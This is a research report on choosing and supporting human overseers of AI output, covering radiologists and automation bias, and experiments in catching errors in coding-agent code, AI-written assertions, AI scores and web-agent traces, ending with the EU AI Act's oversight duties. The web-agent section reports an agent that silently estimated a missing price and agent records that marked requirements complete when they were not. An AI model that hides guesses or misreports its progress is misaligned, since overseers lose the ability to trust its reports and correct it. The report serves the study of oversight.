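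Radiologists differ partly in their criterion, which is how suspicious a mammogram must look before they refer a woman for further tests. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* analysed 106,093 screening examinations in the Netherlands and found that individual radiologists detected between 52% and 75% of the cancers. Those who referred more women also detected more cancers (correlation 0.75), as would be expected if their criteria differed.

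The Dutch study showed no relationship between radiologists' experience and how many cancers they found. But the reported statistics imply that there were only eight radiologists, too few to rule out a strong relationship. Among the 28 radiologists in the other study, the 21 who read mammograms routinely had almost the same hit rate as the other seven but raised fewer false alarms (on 34% of the images without cancer, compared with 44%).

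Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied a much larger group, 905 radiologists and breast physicians, in *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*. Each read at least one set of 60 cases, 20 of them with cancer. The researchers scored each reader by AUC, the chance that the reader would rate a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

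| Mammogram cases read per week | Readers | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 261 | 0.78 |
| 20 to 50 | 72 | 0.84 |
| 51 to 100 | 113 | 0.85 |
| 101 to 150 | 122 | 0.86 |
| 151 to 200 | 167 | 0.85 |
| Over 200 | 157 | 0.87 |

Most of the gain comes at the lowest reading volumes. The United States requires mammogram readers to interpret 960 cases every two years, or about nine a week, which falls in the weakest band. European countries require at least 5,000 a year, or about 96 a week. A Norwegian study found the best performance among radiologists who read 4,000 to 10,000 a year, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume*. These findings don't prove that reading more images improves performance, because good readers may take on more work and weak ones may give it up.

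Gandomkar and colleagues also tried to predict each reader's AUC from details such as volume, hours and years of experience. The predictions correlated 0.60 with the actual scores. That overstates how well these details alone predict AUC, because the model also used the difficulty of the case set, and different readers took different sets. Given one reader from the top half and one from the bottom half, the model would pick the better one about 78% of the time. A simpler model using only weekly volume and case difficulty would do so 68% of the time.

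A screening programme has good reason to choose its readers carefully, because a few of them may do most of the readings. In a study of screening in Stockholm from 2008 to 2015, 24 of the 110 radiologists did 82% of the readings, according to figures in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation*.

### Testing aptitude before training

Trainees can't be chosen by reading volume or years of experience because they don't have either yet. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) write in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* that most errors in interpreting medical images are errors of perception. A test of visual ability is therefore an obvious candidate for choosing trainees.

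*Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging* (Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier, 2017) describes the Vanderbilt Chest Radiograph Test, which Isabel Gauthier's group at Vanderbilt University built for people who have never read an X-ray. Each question shows two chest X-rays side by side, and one of the four lungs contains a cancerous nodule. The person clicks on the lung that seems to contain it and then sees the nodule circled in red. The test has 80 questions, including two that only check attention, and takes about 20 minutes.

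Every real question contains exactly one nodule, so nobody can score well just by tending to report cancer. The test also measures how well people learn from examples, since it gives them no description of a nodule beforehand. In a pilot without feedback, people did no better than chance.

The researchers needed three versions to make the test reliable enough. The first two had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.61. For the third, they kept the questions that best separated strong from weak scorers, and reliability rose to 0.80 in a new group of 108 novices. These novices averaged 53% (guessing would give 25%), with a standard deviation of 10 points. Five radiology professionals averaged 82%, which suggests the test measures something relevant to the job, though mostly something they had learned.

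The group also wanted to know whether people who score well have a talent specific to X-rays or a broader one. Gauthier and colleagues have proposed a general object recognition ability, *o*, which is skill at telling similar-looking objects apart, whatever the objects are. The group tests it with computer-generated objects that nobody has seen before, because people can recognise familiar objects from practice, as car enthusiasts do with cars.

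Smithson, Eichbaum and Gauthier (2023), in *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images*, estimated *o* from two tests. In the first, people memorised six "Greebles", a family of invented objects, and then picked out one of them from a set of three, sometimes from a new angle. In the second, they saw an invented object for a fraction of a second and then judged whether the next was the same object, possibly turned or resized. The researchers converted both scores to standard deviations from the average and took the mean. The two tests correlated only about 0.3, because each also measures skills specific to its format. Averaging them reduces the influence of those skills, and the result correlates about 0.8 with a fuller estimate from six tests. The ability is distinct from intelligence and visual working memory.

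In novices, *o* predicts performance with medical images only weakly. Sunday and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between the chest X-ray test and a memory test with invented objects. Smithson and colleagues asked people to pick the cancerous one of three white blood cells, 60 times. In their first experiment, 80 people got feedback on whether they were right, but only for the first 10 questions, and the correlation with *o* was 0.03. In a second experiment, the correlation was 0.11 for 122 people with the same limited feedback and 0.26 for another 122 who got feedback throughout.

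Smithson and colleagues suspect that people without feedback stick to a simple rule they form early, such as one about a cell's shape. People given feedback would see that the rule fails and start comparing each cell with ones they remember, which *o* would help them do. If so, aptitude matters most in jobs where people learn from their mistakes. A correlation of 0.26 is still modest. Choosing the top fifth of applicants by *o* would raise average accuracy on the blood-cell test from 66% to about 73%.

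The relationship between object recognition ability (*o*) and performance may be stronger among people with equal experience. In *Both fluid intelligence and visual object recognition ability relate to nodule detection*, radiologists and people in other jobs took the chest X-ray test. Experience accounted for about 50% of the variation in scores. Together, *o* and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, accounted for a further 15%. That is nearly a third of what experience left unexplained, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.55. However, this correlation is for both abilities combined, and the study measured test scores, not diagnoses of real patients. Including complete novices also makes experience look more important than it would among radiologists alone.

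In another experiment, *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* trained novices to sense whether a mammogram looked abnormal overall. The participants divided into learners and non-learners, which suggests that some people may not benefit from this kind of training at all. None of these studies followed students through a radiology training programme, so it is unknown whether the high scorers would become the best radiologists.

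Object recognition ability also predicts who can spot AI-generated faces, according to Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026). This ability therefore seems to carry over between tasks better than most search skills, so it is a reasonable thing to test in people who check many kinds of images.

### Who gains from AI advice

AI can improve radiologists' performance on average. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking experiment with 150 mammography examinations, reported a higher average AUC when readers had AI support. However, some readers can get worse even when the average improves.

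In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for the radiologists who benefit from AI. They analysed data from 140 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without it. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. The researchers measured error as the distance between this estimate and the correct probability. Typical errors without AI were between 6 and 14 points.

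The AI reduced the average error by less than a tenth of a point. Individual radiologists' results ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a worsening of 1.3. Yu and colleagues tested whether having more than six years of experience, specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before predicted which radiologists would benefit. None of these factors predicted it reliably, alone or in combination.

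Radiologists' unaided skill did not predict how much they gained from AI advice either. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship when they used separate images to measure skill and to calculate gains. When they used the same unaided readings for both, every extra point of unaided error appeared to add a third of a point of improvement. Reusing the readings makes weak radiologists seem to benefit most, because a radiologist who does badly on one set of images partly by bad luck will probably do better on the next, with or without AI.

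However, radiologists who were more accurate without AI remained more accurate with it. An employer who wants the most accurate AI-assisted readings can therefore still choose the radiologists who read best without AI, even though it may not help them more than it helps others.

Other studies do find that the least experienced readers gain most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most. In the paper's own results, however, emergency medicine specialists gained 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of collapsed lung, so experienced doctors can benefit too. Who benefits also depends on the tool. Yu and colleagues' system gave only probabilities and did not mark the location of suspected problems, and a newer system that explains its findings might help different people.

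The radiologists' gains depended heavily on the AI's accuracy. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the correct one, their error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points. Mistakes that large were rare, affecting 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate group. These figures don't precisely measure how much the radiologists deferred to the AI, because its biggest mistakes may have occurred on unusual images.

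### When the AI is wrong

To see how people respond to bad advice, researchers have to control when it appears. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. It is related to complacency, which is a failure to check what a machine is doing, but it involves following the machine's bad advice.

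In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. They believed a new AI system was suggesting ratings, but *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, explains that the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
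|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when it was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Standard deviation between readers when it was wrong | 14.0 points | 11.6 points | 9.1 points |
| Standard deviation from luck alone | 11.5 points | 12.5 points | 14.4 points |

The three groups performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were about twice as likely as the others to reach the right answer. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have missed this difference. The drop in the table does not measure only the harm from wrong suggestions, because both rows come from readings with advice, and correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first row.

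Readers within each group varied about as much as, or less than, they would by luck alone if the 12 images were equally hard. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of individual talent beyond experience, although a test of 27 people on 12 images could easily fail to detect it.

This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that experience did not predict who gained from AI advice. They averaged over all the AI's predictions, most of which were roughly right, whereas Dratsch and colleagues examined wrong predictions separately. Resisting the AI's rare mistakes has little effect on such an average, but it may be what an employer wants from an overseer.

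*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment from 2025, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels) on 20 scans, with and without AI advice. Without AI, readers at all three levels of experience judged about 60% of the scans on which the AI would raise a false alarm to be unremarkable. When readers saw the false alarms, the figure fell to 23% among the inexperienced and 47% among the moderately experienced, but was 63% among the very experienced. There were apparently only three readers at each level, though, so one unusually stubborn or trusting person could have changed the result.

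Experience may protect readers less when the AI fails to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested 10 readers from Britain's breast screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers assessed mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. For cancers the AI missed, their median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

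False alarms from the AI did not have the same effect. On normal mammograms that the AI had marked as suspicious, the readers' own false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%. The system displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured readers about a region they would otherwise have worried about. On one normal mammogram, where the highest score was 35, six of ten readers raised a false alarm without AI and two did with it.

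Both changes would also occur if readers had become less willing to report cancer in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the order. Eye tracking offers some evidence that the advice mattered, since Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that readers' visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. But the change was small. On cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it.

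Experience with AI seems to give clinicians little protection against wrong AI advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), wrong AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 63% to 53%. Accuracy fell from 64% to 55% among those with experience of AI and from 65% to 55% among those without it. When the system withheld doubtful predictions, overall accuracy recovered to 62%, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition.

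*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had, so the problem may not be specific to machines. Newer systems might be more persuasive because they can explain a wrong answer fluently. *Augmentation or erosion* describes this as a plausible concern, but the studies it reviewed had not tested it directly.

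### Finding disease and rejecting bad advice

People who detect well without AI are not reliably the best at rejecting its wrong advice. Yu and colleagues found that they tend to be more accurate than others when using AI, but that result combines good and bad advice. The aneurysm readers performed similarly without AI but very differently when it misled them. None of these experiments reports the correlation between a person's unaided accuracy and the share of wrong suggestions they reject.

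Detection skill must still help, because people are unlikely to reject a wrong answer they would have given themselves. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of these, they were also wrong without AI. In the other 12, they were correct without AI but wrong with it. People and AI evidently struggle with many of the same cases, so a human reviewer catches fewer AI errors than if their mistakes were unrelated.

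Those 12 changes are more worrying than they look as a share of all 120 observations. The pathologists were right without AI in at most 39 observations, so they gave up at least 31% of their correct answers. Better detection skill could have reduced the 81 shared errors, but keeping the 12 correct diagnoses would have required confidence in a judgement the pathologists had already made.

A person can also judge a case correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors saw breast images with misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. A test that only asked them to classify the images would have counted these cases as correct.

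Researchers have not agreed on what else makes a person resistant to automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds the evidence inconclusive on whether inexperience, overconfidence, workload or trust consistently contributes to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor, but notes that the size of the bias also appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions. An employer may find it easier to change those conditions than to change its staff.

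*Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to find out who relies on AI. Participants answered questions about their personality, their trust in automation and how much they enjoy thinking, then searched for a T among Ls. Half of the displays contained a T, so the low-prevalence effect should have had little influence. The researchers measured each person's accuracy without help, then gave them an AI adviser that was right about half the time. The conference abstract gives no results.

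Matching the AI's accuracy to each person's is useful because it removes an obvious reason to defer to the AI. Suppose a person and the AI are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of the displays and be right on 94% of those. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so always following the AI gains nothing. The person can do better only by knowing which of their own answers are more likely to be wrong.

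This also limits what an employer could learn from the results, because better searchers in the experiment got a better adviser, while a hospital or airport gives everyone the same system. A selection study would need to give everyone the same advice, with the same planted errors, and also test each person without advice on separate images. If the true correlation between detecting targets without advice and rejecting wrong advice were 0.30, the study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of finding it, and more if the tests were short. Most of the experiments with wrong advice have had fewer than 30 people.

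## Who catches planted errors in AI output

A radiologist can read an image without help and compare the AI's advice with it. Many overseers instead have to check work that an AI system did alone, such as a computer program, an answer to a legal question or a price it looked up on the web. Only a few experiments have measured how many errors people find in such work, and even fewer have tested who finds the most.

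### Silent defects from a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks. Participants had to use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself, and the researchers controlled what it first produced. In two tasks, this initial code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Before submitting the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

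In one task, an agent wrote a program to total members' charges. The program was supposed to subtract refunds but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). Success depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged classes running back to back.

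Most failures did not come from skipping the review. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got:

| Step reached | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. So 34 of the 43 failures happened because the participant never produced evidence of the defect. In five others, the evidence was on the screen but the participant misread it, and in the remaining four, the participant recognised the defect but did not fix it. The first kind of failure resembles a selection error in visual search, where the searcher never looks at the target, and the second resembles an identification error. The first kind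 was much more common here.

Participants were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures. Time was a better indicator of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But some of the extra time probably went to repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer the successful reviewers searched. Longer tasks also didn't always have higher success rates, since the refund task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time.

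People also rated how thoroughly they had checked each task. Each person tended to give higher ratings to tasks where they had spent longer and run the code more often. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not reliably check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. Asking applicants how careful they are would therefore be a poor way to choose reviewers.

### Why the second round went better

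After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They had fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round, and they fixed 51% in the second. The share who did extra checking barely changed, from about 92% to 91%, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%.

Participants may have improved after feedback because they learned to check better, or only because they became more suspicious. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, concluded that the questions might contain a trap. Greater suspicion could also have led people to change code that was already correct, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report false alarms, so d' cannot be calculated. The study also had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

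If suspicion was the cause, it may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the drop could easily be much smaller in a larger group. Still, it fits the older finding that people stop checking automation that seems to be working. Four of the six tasks also began with defective code, so a reviewer whose agent is usually right would have fewer reminders to be suspicious.

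### Programming skill and practice with AI

Dissanayake and colleagues compared participants by how they rated their own Python skills.

| Self-rated skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% (2 of 12) |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% (18 of 46) |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% (8 of 14) |

The trend is plausible because it is hard to find a mistake in code one does not understand, but it depends on very few people. If the advanced group had fixed two fewer defects, its rate would have been 43%, close to that of the intermediate group. The correlation between skill and defects fixed was 0.34, but with 36 participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.60. Experience with AI agents did not predict success.

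Two silent defects per person are also too few to show whether some people have a lasting talent for catching them. Excluding one person with only one recorded result, 16 participants fixed one defect and missed the other, and the totals imply that six fixed both and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had the same chance of success in each round, luck alone would produce about five people who fixed both, 18 who fixed one and 12 who fixed neither. The actual results are almost the same, and they imply a correlation of only about 0.11 between success in the first round and in the second.

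Programmers may still differ in this ability. The true correlation could be as high as 0.43, and differences in task difficulty would hide some of the consistency in people's performance. But an employer could not have used first-round results to pick the people who did best in the second round.

### Judging AI-written assertions

A larger experiment found no link between programming skill and catching AI errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, and programmers use it to catch faults automatically. Participants read short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. The errors were real mistakes by two older models,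 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than planted ones.

The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d' of 0.62. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement. In the hardest case, a function returned the items two lists had in common, each listed once. The wrong assertion failed only if the first list contained a duplicate. Just 10% of the programmers who saw the wrong assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

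Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice with assertions or use of AI predicted accuracy. Their result deserves more weight than that of Dissanayake and colleagues because they tested more than twice as many people and collected about eight judgements from each. But most of their participants had at least moderate Python skills, so the sample may have included too few beginners to show a gap. The tasks also differed. A skilled programmer with an agent's code can think of a test that exposes an error and run it, and that may matter more than skill at judging a single line on a survey page.

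Programmers took 123 seconds on average to reject a wrong assertion and 97 to accept one. The task involved no repairs, so it gives clearer evidence than the coding tasks that finding an error takes longer than missing it. In a follow-up, ten other programmers explained their reasoning aloud while making 50 judgements in total. They made 11 mistakes, seven of them in the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition.

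The programmers were no more accurate when an AI-written comment described the assertion, even if the description was exact. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made the programmers more confident than having no comment did, though their accuracy was, if anything, lower.

### Checking an AI judge of teaching videos

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in their AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The system scores videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, with a warning that it could be wrong, and said how far they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they analyzed 26 of these errors.

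The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. From these rates:

d' = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

c = −[z(0.44) + z(0.10)] / 2 = −(−0.15 − 1.28) / 2 = 0.72

With a d' of 1.13, an expert shown a planted score and a correct score side by side would pick out the planted one about 79% of the time. The experts still missed more than half of the errors, partly because their criterion for disputing a score was strict. If the equal-width model holds, with a neutral criterion they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also disputed 29% of the correct scores.

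Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts disputed 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Even a two-point error is large on a five-point scale, though, and the experts had already scored the same videos themselves. Someone who sees the AI's answer first might catch fewer errors. But teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts' own scores agreed only moderately, so some of the apparent misses may have been sincere agreement with the planted score.

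Dong and colleagues do not report how many errors each expert caught, so the published results do not show whether some experts were better than others. Other researchers could check, because the individual ratings were released and all 12 experts saw the same errors. With 26 errors each, even equally skilled experts would differ by chance in the share of errors they caught, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

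### Following an agent's steps on the web

Some AI agents carry out tasks in a web browser and leave a trace, a record of their steps, reasoning and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of whether people can use a trace to find errors. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

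The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each version came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The format may also matter, because participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the approach, which can be sensible even when one step fails.

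In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each entry to the evidence for it. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, though in such a small study that difference could be chance. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

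The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The display's green ticks may have contributed, because one appeared beside every requirement listed as complete in the agent's own record, even when the record was wrong.

Better design can still help. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2024) reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the way the screen presented the material significantly affected how well they detected errors.

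For three of these experiments it is possible to work out both rates. The last column combines the two displays.

| | AI-written assertions (Kaufman and Murali) | Scores for teaching videos (Dong and colleagues) | Answers from a web agent (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output rejected | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Correct output rejected | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.62 | 1.13 | 1.84 |
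| Criterion (c) | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

In all three experiments, people caught about half of the errors and leaned towards accepting the AI's work. At least a quarter of the output was wrong in each experiment. If the low-prevalence effect also applies to this kind of review, people would catch a smaller share of errors when a system rarely makes them.

### Research that increased trust in wrong answers

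More time and a search engine do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated the right answer themselves. They then saw the AI's answer, knowing that the AI was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received suggestions from the AI about what to look up.

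The AI was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done just as well by accepting every AI answer without reading it. After the research, they were more confident in the AI even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. When they found no contrary evidence, many took that as a reason to believe the answer. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

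Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is one explanation. Lack of knowledge is another, since a person who knows no contract law may not recognise the sentence that refutes an answer. The suggestions were also weak. Experts reviewed those for the questions the AI had got wrong and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a beginner in a useful direction.

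Individual differences were small. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points, no more than luck would produce if every question were equally hard. In the statistical model, questions varied about three times as much as people did, and experience in law or medicine made no significant difference. But heavy reliance on the AI would also make scores similar, because anyone who accepted all its answers would score 36 out of 48. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much people would differ on material they understood well enough to challenge the AI's answers.

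Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, longer conversations with the model were less likely to end in the right answer. The researchers suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy raises the joint score, but people using it catch only the errors they could have corrected without investigating.

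### Differences between human code reviewers

Research on how programmers review human-written code gives a better idea of how much individuals differ. In one experiment, 30 developers looked for security flaws in a small web application that had seven known ones. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so the developers may have differed partly in how readily they raised an alarm, like the Dutch radiologists who referred more women and found more cancers. But seven flaws are too few to rank 30 people well, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit of experience.

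Whether reviewers catch an error can depend more on what they are looking for than on who they are. In an experiment described in *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code containing two security flaws. Those told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a flaw as those who were not. This probably refers to odds rather than percentages, because about 21% of the developers without the instruction seem to have found the easier flaw, and eight times that would be more than 100%. One participant admitted concentrating on the code's structure and readability instead of security. An employer who tested these developers without telling them what to look for might have mistaken a difference in focus for a difference in ability.

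In another experiment with 146 participants, an instruction helped people find a flaw in how a program checked its input, but many still missed it unless the code made it obvious how an attacker could exploit it. How often people reviewed code also mattered, which suggests that relevant practice may count for more than years in the profession.

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli studied working memory, which an employer could measure before hiring. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to a real program, to which the researchers had added defects. Forty-five also took a working memory test that required them to remember items while doing another task.

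Working memory was moderately associated with finding "delocalised" defects, which are impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. It had almost no association with finding other defects. This makes sense, because a reviewer comparing two distant parts of a program must keep one in mind while reading the other. But a study of 45 people would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about half the time, so the result needs repeating before anyone uses it in hiring.

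Reviewers also found a larger share of the defects in the small change. Baum and colleagues argue that people with average working memory can still review code usefully and that a team benefits from different kinds of reviewers. Asking an AI agent for smaller changes might help all reviewers.

### Recognising AI-written text

Heavy users of AI do have a clear advantage at one task, telling whether a human or an AI wrote an article. In 2025 Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that people who often used language models for writing were very good at this, even without training. The majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Voting can hide individual mistakes, but if those mistakes were unrelated, each person would still have to be right about 93% of the time to produce that result. These people noticed words that AI models overuse, and qualities such as formality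 and lack of originality.

People who are good at recognising AI-written text may not be good at finding its errors, because the two tasks depend on different evidence. Signs of AI authorship run through a whole article, so a reader who misses one will soon meet another, whereas an error may be a single wrong number in an otherwise excellent report. A model also tends to write in the same style whether it is right or wrong, and an overseer usually already knows that the text came from an AI, so recognising the style doesn't help.

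In the available results, frequent use of AI predicted neither who fixed the coding agent's silent defects nor who rejected wrong assertions. People who use a system often may learn how it writes without learning to tell when it is wrong, especially if they rarely find out about its mistakes.

### Faults that have no shape

A screener who knows the shape of a gun and looks in the right place has a good chance of recognising one in an X-ray. The missing refunds can't be recognised by appearance, because code that ignores refunds can look as tidy as code that subtracts them. Code that ignores them would be correct for a business that never gave any, and is wrong here only because refunds count under the requirements. Such a fault is semantic, meaning that it lies in what the code does rather than how it looks. To find it, a reviewer has to compare the code with something else, such as the requirements,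 a source or knowledge of the subject.

The search also differs. A screener searches an image of a suitcase, which contains a limited number of objects. A programmer searches for circumstances in which the code might fail, and a program may accept more combinations of inputs than anyone could try. The reviewer therefore has to guess where the code is likely to be wrong and then create the evidence, for instance by entering a charge and an equal refund. Most of the failures with the coding agent occurred before participants had created such evidence, when they ran general checks or tested the wrong risk.

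Eye tracking was less useful here than in the laboratory searches for weapons. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where participants looked, but general patterns of eye movement did not reliably distinguish tasks in which they caught a defect from tasks in which they missed it. Pauses in typing were more informative. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they did not. They may have used the extra time to read and think.

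Looking harder doesn't help someone who lacks the necessary knowledge. One video in Dong and colleagues' study wrongly placed the copying of DNA in an early stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, rather than before meiosis begins. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone. One of them admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge it.

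The line between the two kinds of fault is not sharp. Radiologists need medical knowledge to interpret what they see, and some faults in code are almost visible. One developer in the security experiment reported finding a flaw because the code explicitly used MD5, an outdated algorithm. Kaufman and Murali's participants did better when they could compare an assertion with the description clause by clause, for example when a requirement that all the numbers be integers was missing. A good eye for detail might help with faults like these, but it seems less likely to help with the refunds or with defects spread over several files. None of these experiments also gave participants a visual search test, so the overlap between the two skills is unknown.

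A test for a semantic fault can be reused, whereas a screener who spots a gun in one bag must still search the next. Once a programmer thinks of testing a charge against an equal refund, a computer can run that test on every later version of the program, including versions the programmer never sees. A team may therefore gain more from people who think of different tests than from several who would all think of the same one.

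## Choosing and training AI overseers: legal duties and a worked programme

The European Union's AI Act will soon require many organisations to have competent people oversee their "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. The Act names no test of competence, so each employer has to work out how to tell whether someone can catch the system's mistakes.

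### What the law requires

The Act divides the work between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended law, the provider must design the system so that overseers can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
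- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

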